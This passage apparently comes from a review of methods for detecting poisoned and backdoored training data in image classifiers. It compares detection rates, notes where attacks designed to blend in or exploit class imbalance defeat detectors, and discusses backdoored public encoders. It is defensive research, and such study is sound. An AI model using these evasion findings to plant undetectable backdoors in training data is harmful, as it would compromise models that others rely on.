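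Yang and colleagues tested this attack and an ordinary one that also blends a pattern into the image. Each attack poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of poisoned images that each of several detectors caught.

| Detector | What it examines | Ordinary attack | Attack designed to blend in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE | Whitened representations | 99.8% | 83.4% |
| Beatrix | Unusual patterns of activations | 96.2% | 40.8% |
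| FLARE | Representations from several layers | 97.8% | 1.0% |
| Confusion training | Which images the network can still fit amid deliberately wrong labels | 100% | 0% |
| AGPD | Directions of gradients | 97.8% | 97.0% |
| SCR | What clean images can't explain | 100% | 98.6% |

AGPD and SCR can still catch a poisoned image that blends in with its class as a whole. But AGPD caught none of the poisoned images in three of the four clean-label attacks on the same data, so its success here doesn't make it a safe choice. SCR also flagged 3.57% of the clean images in the blending attack. If those all came from the target class, SCR flagged about a third of that class's clean images.

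Lin and colleagues designed two attacks to evade RPP. With classes of equal size, RPP detected 99.7% of the poisoned images in one attack and 90.0% in the other. When the largest class was 200 times as large as the others, these figures fell to 46.5% and 59.7%. Evading detection had a drawback for the attacker, who had to poison 10% of the data in the first attack to keep its success rate above 90%.

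Neither comparison included an LID-based detector. If poisoned examples have mostly clean neighbours at ordinary distances, their LIDs and density ratios should be ordinary too, so LID has no obvious advantage against such attacks over the detectors that failed.

### A representation learned from the suspect data

A network trained on the suspect data can hide flipped labels, and an outside encoder can hide a backdoor, as Dey and Islam found. The better choice therefore depends on the kind of anomaly, which the user usually doesn't know in advance.

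Running a detector on both representations would cover more cases, but it would also produce false alarms from both. Another option is to look for examples whose neighbours differ between the two representations. An image of a dog with the false label "cat" should be near other dogs in an outside encoder and near cats in a network that has memorised the label. An image with a trigger and a false label should show a similar change. This check might miss clean-label poisons, because their labels are correct, and it might flag a clean but difficult image because the outside encoder represents it poorly.

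An outside encoder may not be trustworthy either. In *SoK*, a review of research on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) note that whoever trained a public model may have used malicious data that its users can't inspect. A backdoor in the encoder could then distort the measurements meant to find backdoors in the training set.

Even a clean encoder may have an unsuitable geometry. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) studied a detector that screens inputs by their distance from each class's average, adjusted for how the class varies. The detector's performance correlated with a combination of the representations' average LID and how tightly the classes clustered, but neither was enough to explain it alone. A low LID may therefore help with one encoder but not another, and a threshold chosen for one encoder may be wrong for the next.

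SCR uses the network trained on the suspect data, so the backdoor remains visible, but compares each image with clean references.

### Tests that resemble use

Abad and colleagues examined 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs. The newest of the five most-used attacks dated from 2021. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, which contradicts the claim in the review's introduction that this almost never happens. Only nine papers measured how well the attacks were hidden.

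The team then ran more than 3,000 experiments of its own on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. Spectral signatures, which had worked well for Tran and colleagues on CIFAR-10, mostly failed on CIFAR-100. The second column shows the average attack success rate after cleaning. The third shows the calculated share of the target class that is poisoned when an attacker relabels images from other classes.

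| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate after spectral signatures | Poisoned share of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 41.4% | 33% |
| 1% | 63.5% | 50% |
| 5% | 79.6% | 83% |
| 20% | 95.3% | 95% |

Class size probably explains much of this failure. Each CIFAR-100 class has only 500 clean images, so a poisoning rate of 1% adds as many poisoned images as there are clean ones. On CIFAR-10, poisoned images would make up only 9% of the target class at the same rate. Once most of the class is poisoned, the class average moves to the poisoned group and the clean images stand out instead. A defender whose dataset has many small classes would have the same problem at poisoning rates that sound low.

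On ImageNet-1K, only Meta-Sift kept the attack success rate below 1% while preserving useful accuracy, at about 71%. The other methods left the backdoor in place, ruined the model's accuracy or failed to finish. But on CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset, Meta-Sift reduced accuracy to about 12%.

Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its published default settings. They acknowledge that this probably understates what some methods can do, and it may partly explain Meta-Sift's low accuracy on CIFAR-100. But a user who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't tune a detector by checking whether it catches them. In ten identical runs of one attack on CIFAR-100, the attack success rate also varied widely for more than half of the defences.

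The review's experiments used only images and tested about 15 of the 183 defences. Of those, only spectral signatures measures the geometry of a training set in the ways described in earlier sections. The results are therefore a warning about how such research is usually done, but they don't directly show how LID detectors would perform.

Users can test a detector on their own data by fixing its settings in advance, planting a known number of wrong labels or images with a backdoor trigger, and counting the catches and false alarms in each class. A second run without planted examples would show how much of the original data the detector deletes, although some of those deletions might be real anomalies. These tests can reveal that a threshold removes a rare class, but they measure detection only for the kinds of anomaly the user planted.
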